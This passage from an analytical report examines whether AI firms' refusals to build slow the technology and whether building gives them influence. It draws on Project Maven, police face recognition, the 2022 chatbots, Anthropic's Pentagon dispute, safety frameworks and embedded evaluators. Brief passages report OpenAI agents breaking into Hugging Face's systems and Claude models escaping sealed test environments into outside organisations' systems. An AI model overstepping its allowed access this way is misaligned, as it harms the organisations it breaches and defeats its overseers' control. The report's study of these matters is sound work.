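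According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of Anthropic, he wrote on X in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and by that standard a three-month delay to the whole field is substantial too. But the runner-up finishes on the day it would have finished anyway, so it gains no time to make its own model safe. The extra months go to everyone else, such as governments writing rules or software companies fixing flaws that the new model could exploit. How much the extra time helps depends on whether those people know they have it and use it.

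No leading AI company has permanently stopped training models for ethical reasons, so nobody has observed the effect that these calculations are meant to estimate. But companies have refused particular customers, uses and releases, and those cases show who steps in, how soon and on what terms.

### Google and Project Maven

Google signed its contract for Project Maven in September 2017, to help the American military analyse drone footage with AI. After staff protested, the head of its cloud business, Diane Greene, told employees in June 2018 that the 18-month contract would lapse the following March. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said (Fortune, 2018). Google executives had played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but according to The Intercept (2018) the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

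Microsoft and Amazon had also competed for Maven contracts and had met less resistance from their own staff. For that reason, Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* judged Google's withdrawal unlikely to delay the development of autonomous weapons. Microsoft began similar work on aerial footage in 2019, for about $30 million, and Amazon followed in 2020, for about $20 million. Jack Poulson, a researcher who had left Google in protest over a different project, discovered these contracts, according to Data Center Dynamics. In December 2019, nine months after Google's contract ran out, The Next Web relayed a report that Palantir was working on Maven itself.

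Palantir, whose chief executive argues openly for AI weapons, did not share Google's objections to the work, and Maven grew. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which relays reporting by Reuters. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Maven began as software for labelling drone images and now analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. Palantir says that people still select and approve the targets.

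In terms of the formula, rivals replaced nearly all of Google's contribution to the contract within about a year. This is good evidence of what happens when a buyer has plenty of money and several willing suppliers. It is weaker evidence about the pace of the technology, because nobody knows whether Maven would have grown faster with Google's engineers. Google also refused only the Pentagon job, and continued to develop image recognition and sell it to other customers.

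Days after Greene's announcement, Google made a broader promise, publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the principles could make the company accountable or keep it out of similar programmes. In February 2025, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who by then led all Google's main AI research, and a colleague justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

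This is the geopolitical version of the argument for building, and a company used it to withdraw an earlier refusal. By spring 2026, Google had agreed to let the military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. If a firm refuses and its rivals replace it, it can later cite that as a reason to return, and its refusal then achieves even less than the arithmetic suggests.

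### Face recognition for the police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later, Amazon said it would stop letting police use its face recognition service, Rekognition, for a year, and in 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely. The day after Amazon's first announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

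Three of the largest technology companies in the world had pulled out of the police market for face recognition within four days, with no formal agreement between them. Even this seemingly strong case of voluntary refusal did not leave police without suppliers, because the three companies were not the main ones. Microsoft said that it was not selling face recognition to American police departments in the first place. Police forces bought mostly from specialists such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, or from Clearview AI, a New York start-up that compares a photograph with billions of images it has collected from the web. None of these firms pulled out. In 2023, Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system.

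The effect was small here for a different reason than in Maven, where Google's share of the contract was large but rivals replaced it. The refusers had only a small share of police sales, so their exit could not have slowed things much even if nobody had replaced them. With an invented share of 5 per cent, for example, the slowing would be 5 per cent even with no replacement. The case is therefore little evidence of what would have happened if Clearview or NEC had refused, which would have been a much harder test of replaceability.

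The refusals were also narrower than they sounded. IBM gave up "general-purpose" face recognition, but in 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise. Microsoft tied its refusal to a national law, which Congress has not passed.

### The chatbots of 2022

Google and Anthropic had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but chose not to offer them to the public. These cases are closer to the question than a refused contract, because the companies held back a new kind of product rather than just turning down a buyer.

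Google described a chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and demonstrated another, LaMDA, in May 2021. Executives declined to release either, partly because the systems made things up and could say offensive things. Two of the engineers behind them, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. In 2017, Google had also published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other modern language model, which made it easier for other firms to build what Google held back.

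Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not deploy it right away, to avoid speeding up the field. The company wrote the following March that it had used the model for safety research instead, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and what the public already had was smaller. The delay did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

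Both companies then gave way quickly. Google's managers declared an internal emergency and opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Anthropic launched Claude that same month. It first offered Claude only to approved users, then opened Claude 2 to the general public in July, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* recounts.

The episode fits the idea that a leading developer's refusal delays a technology by the length of its lead. The public got a capable chatbot once the next developer willing to release one was ready. The delay was perhaps six to eight months counting from Claude's training, or eighteen months counting from the LaMDA demonstration. Both figures are upper limits, because some of that time would have gone to testing anyway, and the 2021 version of LaMDA might not have impressed the public as ChatGPT did. Google also had business reasons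 to wait. It had a reputation to protect and earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might undercut, so its restraint is poor evidence of what a firm's ethical concerns can achieve on their own.

The delay also didn't stop Google and Anthropic from training larger models. It postponed the moment when hundreds of millions of people, and the investors watching them, saw what the models could do. If that moment set off the spending that followed, postponing it may have slowed the technology as well, but there is no way to test this.

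### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best-documented case of replacement. By then the military was using Claude in classified systems, including Palantir's Maven software. The department wanted to be free to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic supported lawful national security uses but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechInformed's account of the company's 27 February statement.

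On 23 February, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful uses. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to relax Anthropic's limits. Amodei refused, and that Friday Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. The label bars military contractors from using a firm's products in their defence work, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Hours later, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models into classified systems.

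The terms on which OpenAI replaced Anthropic are harder to establish. Tom's Hardware (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had accepted "functionally identical conditions" from OpenAI, though they had not yet signed a formal contract. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI said that its safeguards went further than Anthropic's and that it would keep control through how it deployed the models, contract terms, and its own staff with security clearances. Yet Fortune reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted language like Google's "any lawful purpose", and that only Anthropic had refused it.

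The effect of Anthropic's refusal depends on which account is right. If OpenAI kept equivalent limits, the military replaced one careful supplier with another, and the refusal changed little. If OpenAI did not, the military got permission for the uses Anthropic had tried to prevent.

Replacing Anthropic's software took much longer than finding another firm to sign. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows around Claude, and would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the system, according to sources cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the transition. In September, officials still had classified work to move (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In mid-October, Palantir's chief technology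 officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had an interest in saying so, because his company sells the software. Even by his account, the change took about seven and a half months.

Anthropic has won one legal challenge and lost the other. The government had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's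 "noble intentions" but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work but does not bar it from the rest of the government.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

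Like the Maven dispute, this one concerns terms of use. Anthropic went on building more capable models, and its refusal could have affected only which models the military used and for what. On that narrower question, replacement was close to complete, though it took some months of rebuilding. The case also involved a risk that the arithmetic leaves out, because the customer was a government that could punish a refusal as well as take its business elsewhere. Fortune noted in May that Google could now argue that turning down the Pentagon's language would carry legal and business risks. Punishing one firm can make the next less willing to refuse, which raises the fraction that rivals replace.

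### What refusing costs the firm

The best-known evidence for the commercial version of the argument comes from Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Its main example is the computer disk-drive industry. Of the 17 firms in that industry in 1976, all but IBM's disk-drive business had failed or been bought by 1995.

Christensen thought that these firms failed because they were well run. In the 1970s, mainframes used 14-inch drives. When start-ups introduced 8-inch drives, mainframe makers told their suppliers they didn't want them because they held too little data, so the suppliers kept improving the larger drives. The start-ups sold to minicomputer makers, a lower-margin business that the leading firms were happy to leave alone. But the smaller drives improved faster than customers' needs grew, and within some years they were good enough for mainframes too. By then the start-ups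 had lower costs and more experience with the smaller drives. Two thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch drive, and eventually all the 14-inch makers left the industry. Christensen called products like the 8-inch drive disruptive, and found the same pattern as drives shrank to 5.25 and then 3.5 inches.

Seagate's history is the closest to a refusal. In the mid-1980s, its engineers built working 3.5-inch drives, but its main customers, desktop computer makers, were not interested, and managers shelved the project. Former employees of Seagate and another drive maker then helped to start Conner Peripherals, which sold the small drives to makers of portable computers. Much the same happened with Google's chatbot engineers. This evidence suggests that when an incumbent turns down a technology, another firm builds it, often with the incumbent's former employees, which supports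 replaceability.

Whether the refuser is ruined is a separate matter, and here Christensen's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in 2015, in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They took 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples in two books, and put them to 79 experts on the industries concerned. They asked whether each case met four conditions:

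- The established firms were steadily improving their existing products.
- Those improvements went beyond what customers needed.
- The firms were able to respond to the new product but failed to.
- They floundered as a result.

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9 per cent, met all four.

The third condition matters most for a firm considering refusal. Where established firms lacked the ability to respond, their decline does not show what a firm loses by choosing not to. King and Baatartogtokh also found more ordinary causes of decline, such as the cost of old commitments, new competitors and changing economies of scale. Their test is strict, since a case drops out if it misses a single condition, and it relies on experts' judgment of events long past. It shows that the disk-drive story is a poor guide to what usually happens, even among examples its supporters picked, but not that firms can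 safely ignore new technology.

A firm that holds back does not always lose its chance. Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988 and is still one of the largest makers of disk drives. Google came late to public chatbots and now supplies the military with AI models. The companies that left police face recognition lost little, since they had sold little of it. Anthropic lost its defence work in 2026 and still listed its shares on the Nasdaq that November. These cases count against the claim that a company must build a technology to survive, although several of the firms recovered by giving up their refusal.

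A company that gave up building frontier AI would be in a harder position. The next model is expensive, and the money comes from selling the current one or from investors who expect the company to keep up. Tech Trenches quotes a warning in Anthropic's own share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The cost of refusing also depends on what else a firm sells. Google could afford to keep a chatbot in the laboratory because its money came from advertising, and IBM could drop face recognition with little effect on its finances. Anthropic has no other business to fall back on, so the commercial pressure on it is real. That pressure also gives it a strong motive to believe that refusing would achieve nothing.

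## Whether building gives a firm influence over the outcome

Even if one firm's refusal to build would change little, building may not give it much influence either. According to the influence premise, however, firms that build can steer the outcome and firms that refuse cannot. The AI industry has produced evidence on both claims.

### The race to the top

Amodei's November essay gives the fullest account of how a builder could influence the outcome. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry, and Anthropic also argues for laws. Amodei insists that the race to the top means showing that careful practice is possible and letting "market-like forces" spread it, not hurrying to build safe AI before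 someone else builds unsafe AI. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because they work without central direction.

He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But he adds in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still run the race to the top, though with less force.

A rival's imitation counts in favour of building only if the rival would not have done the same anyway, and only as far as the copied practice lowers the risk. In the invented example from earlier, the careful firm's own models added 2 points of risk, so its influence had to take more than 2 points off the risk from everyone else. Suppose a safety practice would take off 4 points if rivals adopted it in full but only 1 point if they adopted its outward form, and there was a 60 per cent chance that law or public pressure would have brought about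 the same change without the firm. The expected reduction in risk due to the firm is then 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 points, if rivals copy only the form, and 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 points, if they adopt the practice in full. Both are less than the 2 points the firm added, so it would need several such successes, or a practice that nobody else was pushing for.

### Techniques, recruits and a seat in policy

Safety techniques do spread once someone publishes them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, described how to train a system on people's judgments about which of two behaviours they preferred. Part of their aim was to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, and nearly every other developer adopted it. But companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, because it made chatbots much more useful. They have no such reason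 to adopt a technique that costs money and only makes a model safer.

Some techniques also come from people who do not build frontier models. A small group of researchers outside the large companies posted a paper on breaking down a language model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. A few weeks later, in October 2023, Anthropic published nearly the same idea, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own work with the method the following year. The group had tested it on small, freely available models, whereas Anthropic could later try it on one of its commercial models. Access to such a model is an advantage of building, though a company could also grant it to outsiders.

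Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from his own experience. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in it after a few candidates have told them. He names no practice or company, so outsiders cannot check this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that it may mislead rivals. Candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so the companies they turn down may overestimate how much recruits care about them. This mistake would still push rivals in the right direction, but perhaps only while they believed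 it.

Amodei says only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. In the best-documented case, however, the Defense Department responded to Anthropic's limits on military use by signing up the company's competitors.

Building does give a firm a part in government policy discussions. In July 2023, the White House agreed voluntary safety commitments with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven had capable models or the money to train them, but they did not share a record of caution. A careful firm therefore joins these discussions alongside less careful ones and still has to win the argument.

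Anthropic's record of influencing policy is mixed. In 2024, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the company helped push amendments to a California safety bill that were meant to ease fears of overburdening developers. Whether the amendments served safety depends on whether one thinks the bill was too strict. The governor vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a narrower successor, which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Amodei also publicly opposed an attempt in Congress in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Much of the industry supported this moratorium, but according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, its supporters could not find even 50 votes in the Senate. Many state officials and campaign groups had also fought it, so nobody can say how much Anthropic contributed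 to its defeat.

The companies' shared welcome for federal action is harder to interpret. When President Trump issued an order in June 2026 on reviewing frontier models before release, Anthropic had already restricted its model Mythos to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. This caution may have made such reviews seem more normal. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, which suggests that it required little of any of them.

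### Safety policies after September 2023

The influence of example is easier to see in the companies' published safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes as the first of its kind. The company would test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and would not release a model that crossed a threshold until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Both follow the same plan of naming dangerous capabilities, testing for them and tying the results to safeguards. Because they came so soon after Anthropic's policy, they look a good deal like imitations of it.

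Governments were pushing in the same direction, however. The White House commitments came two months before Anthropic's policy. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt such policies. Anthropic also thanked ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, for helping to develop its policy. Anthropic was most plausibly one of three contributors: an outside group supplied much of the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could sign up to it, and governments then had something to ask other companies for.

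Companies adopted the form much more widely than the substance. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen companies against their Seoul promise after the February 2025 deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it, and six received an F. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. The group also found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it was unclear whether companies would have taken the same measures without the White House commitments.

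Some of the later copying weakened the policies. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level. It had promised in 2023 to define the fourth level first, including the tests that would give early warning of it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was "outdated", and the company said its current policy did include capability thresholds for the fourth level. By early 2026, Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause alone. On that point, it had moved further toward its rivals' conditional promises than they had moved toward its original pledge.

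### Evaluators inside the companies

In Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic offered a team of outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI the same day. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

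Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions can be used to judge whether embedding evaluators is more than a formality. The signatories asked companies to choose evaluators with no other significant business with them, use several organisations with different expertise, and let evaluators publish with only narrow redactions. They also asked that evaluators be protected from retaliation and have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

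Anthropic met some of these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the first evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. That does not meet the letter's condition on independence. The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October comes much closer. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval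 to publish.

The agreements OpenAI signed with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will send a team of six for four months, but OpenAI will choose which employees the team may speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR will examine a single large training run. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main task in Amodei's proposal. He still thinks the work is valuable and the partners credible.

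OpenAI thus copied the promise within hours and part of the substance two months later. It might also have acted without Anthropic. By its own account, it had supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and both firms were responding to that incident. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Hassabis's July essay had already started talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on an industry body to test models. California had just sued OpenAI when it announced its agreements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI connected them to the White House accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

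The accord looks like a further dilution of Amodei's proposal. Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). More companies made this promise, but it commits each of them to less. It is voluntary and does not mention employee-like access.

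But no law or government had asked for employee-like access, and Altman took the phrase from a competitor. Critics now judge OpenAI by that standard. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. A promise copied from a competitor can help outsiders hold a company to account, even if the company meant little by it.

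Even full access would not prove that a company was safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it was very hard to learn much from test results beyond the settings of the tests. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers.

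### Setting an example from second place

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's footnote weakens the case for racing, because a firm that can run the race to the top from second place can have much of the influence without pushing the frontier as hard. He also thinks the safety standard that Anthropic treats as the "top" is woefully inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's strategy speeds up its rivals' progress towards superintelligence in return for their adopting a standard that would not be safe enough.

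The two episodes mostly support him on the first point. When Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI had the leading model and Anthropic was a much smaller company, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies within eight months. By September 2026, Anthropic was at or near the front. Altman answered faster that time, but OpenAI delivered less of what he had promised. Two cases cannot isolate the effect of a lead, especially since government pressure differed between them, but nothing here suggests that Anthropic needed to be first.

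Amodei could reply that second place is very close to the frontier. A firm far behind would not worry its rivals or win recruits from them. It would also fail to show that careful practice is compatible with commercial success, which a laboratory with no products cannot show. This is a good argument for building something competitive, but a much weaker one for releasing the most capable model.

### When competition changes the firm

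The market can also influence the firm. OpenAI's founders expected this and put the company under a nonprofit board whose duty was to its mission and not to investors. On 17 November 2023, that board fired Altman, implying in a statement that he was untrustworthy and had endangered the mission. It reversed the decision within five days. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) recounts that employees and investors revolted and forced the board to reinstate him and remove most of its own members.

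Safety and profit were not the only issues in Altman's dismissal. Some directors thought he had told them too little about his investments in other companies, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. A law firm that OpenAI hired later concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. But the crisis showed that the board could not overrule the company's commercial side. Employees held stock whose value depended on the company's growth, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A safeguard that depends on staff accepting large losses may fail the first time someone tries to use it.

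The pressure usually shows up in smaller decisions. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, suggested to Altman that the company "pivot to safety" and ease off on new products. Kokotajlo said Altman seemed to agree but very little changed. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on control of future AI, claimed after leaving that OpenAI had not kept its pledge to give safety a fifth of its computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the pledge that summer.

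Other companies changed in similar ways after ChatGPT. In interviews for CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, more than a dozen people in the industry described shorter timelines and less rigorous safety testing. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff in a memo to stop "building nanny products". OpenAI released a model in April 2025 even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was off, and later admitted this was the wrong call.

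The most systematic treatment, Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for ethical oversight that exists on paper but has little effect on a company's decisions. Unlike in ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image, the people doing the oversight may be entirely sincere. But faster releases leave them less time, they can advise but not stop a launch, and responsibility is spread across legal, policy, engineering and product teams. Frimpong found this pattern in all four companies. Microsoft, whose formal rules were well developed before the boom, showed less open conflict but faced the same pressures.

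His evidence cannot show that competition caused the pattern. He worked alone from public documents and press reports, and interviewed nobody. He chose the four companies partly because they had had public disputes over ethics, so he was likely to find trouble, and he did not compare them with a company under little competitive pressure. Anthropic was not among the four. Still, his mechanisms match what departing employees describe, and they do not depend on bad intentions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, it is easy for people to reason that they must cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race.

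The argument for building is especially vulnerable to gradual compromise because it treats staying competitive as a condition of doing good. A firm that believes this can justify almost any single concession that keeps it competitive. Each concession may be reasonable, but after enough of them the firm no longer serves the purpose it stayed competitive for.

### What people outside have achieved

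Those who refuse to build can still have a say, contrary to the other half of the influence premise. Governments obtained the Seoul promises from sixteen companies, including some that showed little interest in Anthropic's example. California legally required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it has sued OpenAI over its conduct. State officials and campaigners helped defeat the moratorium on state laws. Academics such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the evaluators' letter, which turned a vague promise into conditions that people could check.

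Employees have sometimes achieved more after leaving a company than they did inside it. Kokotajlo's advice to Altman had little effect while he worked at OpenAI. After he and others left, the press exposed exit agreements under which former staff could lose their vested stock if they criticised the company, and OpenAI removed those terms in May 2024. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two from Google DeepMind then published a letter asking AI companies for stronger protection for people who speak out. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, after researchers had left his own company and warned about the technology. Those resignations may have influenced Anthropic, which was supposed to be influencing other companies.

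A serious weakness of outsiders is that they know only what companies show them or what insiders pass on. METR got inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies let it in, and OpenAI can set narrower terms for the next visit. When OpenAI fired Balesni and two colleagues, it said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of the three believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Resignation works only once for each person, and a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field.

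Governments can compel access, but have mostly not done so. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three firms planned to launch their standards body without government oversight. Builders therefore have an advantage where the law is weak, since they decide what outsiders may see. But their own preference for voluntary rules helps to preserve that advantage. A firm that used its influence to win outsiders a legal right of access would make the influence premise less true and probably make the world safer.

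Much of what outsiders achieved relied on people who had first worked at a frontier developer. That gives a worried engineer some reason to join one, but it is hardly a reason to found another.

### Whose hands are better

Influence helps only if the firm would use it better than whoever would take its place. Almost every founder in the field has claimed that their firm would. Altman proposed OpenAI because he did not want Google to be first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they believed OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. Musk started xAI in 2023 and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, each presenting his company as the safer way to build AI. Each new company added a competitor, and at most one of them can be the best. Most of the founders were probably sincere, so a founder's sincerity is no evidence that the claim is true.

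Choices that sacrifice revenue or a competitive lead are better evidence, because a firm that cares only about winning would not make them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it did lose defence work by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances left it no choice. A full list of the occasions when a company's safety and revenue goals conflicted, including those when it chose revenue, would help in judging the premise, but none has published one.

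Independent comparisons help too, and Anthropic has usually done well in them. The Midas Project gave it a B-, the best of sixteen grades, but beating the others is a low standard when most of them failed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a staff survey about how employees used the company's models gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR say so, but the finding is a reason not to treat the company's own assurances as settled.

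Anthropic has also had safety failures. Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and got into the real systems of outside organisations. Amodei calls such incidents less severe than the one at Hugging Face. METR is investigating, and its findings will be better evidence of their severity than his judgment.

A firm's present conduct is also little guide to how it will act under greater pressure. In 2015 OpenAI had a nonprofit structure, a public mission and founders who worried openly about concentrated power, and an observer could reasonably have trusted it more than its competitors. It matters more whether anyone can make a firm keep its promises when its leaders would prefer not to. Evaluators who can publish without the firm's permission provide some of that constraint, and laws provide a stronger form. Anthropic's internal safeguards have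 not yet been tested in a crisis like OpenAI's.

The premise also depends on a comparison with what would really have happened without the firm, not with the most careless competitor anyone can imagine. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its founders and the safety researchers who later followed them might have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have been a different company. They might have lost every argument there, as Kokotajlo did, but he made his case after many of the company's most worried people had already left.

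## Whether joining speeds up the race

A firm that is more careful than all its rivals can still make the world more dangerous by joining the race. Its arrival may push the others to spend more, release sooner and test less. Step 5 of the argument for building is that this harm is smaller than the good the firm does through its influence.

A break-even rule makes the comparison explicit. Let R be the risk of disaster if the firm stays out. Suppose the firm's influence cuts that risk by a fraction r, while its entry raises it by a fraction a because everyone hurries. The risk after it joins is then

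R × (1 − r) × (1 + a)

and building helps only if (1 − r)(1 + a) is below 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, take a risk of 20 per cent, an influence that cuts it by 10 per cent and an entry that raises it by 20 per cent. The result is 0.20 × 0.9 × 1.2, or 21.6 per cent. The firm's influence is real, and it still does harm by joining.

R drops out of the condition, so a firm cannot justify entering by saying that disaster is unlikely anyway. The largest increase a that a cut of r can offset is r/(1 − r). A cut of 10 per cent offsets an increase of about 11 per cent, and a cut of half offsets a doubling. In the invented example at the start of the report, the careful firm brought the risk down from 10 points to 8. That 20 per cent cut would have offset an increase of 25 per cent, or 2 points, but its rivals' haste added 3.

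Founders are likely to overestimate the good their firm does relative to how much it speeds up the race. A firm can list the techniques it has published and the policies that rivals copied, but it is harder to see how much it has hurried other companies, because the effect is spread over many internal decisions and those companies seldom explain why they moved a release forward.

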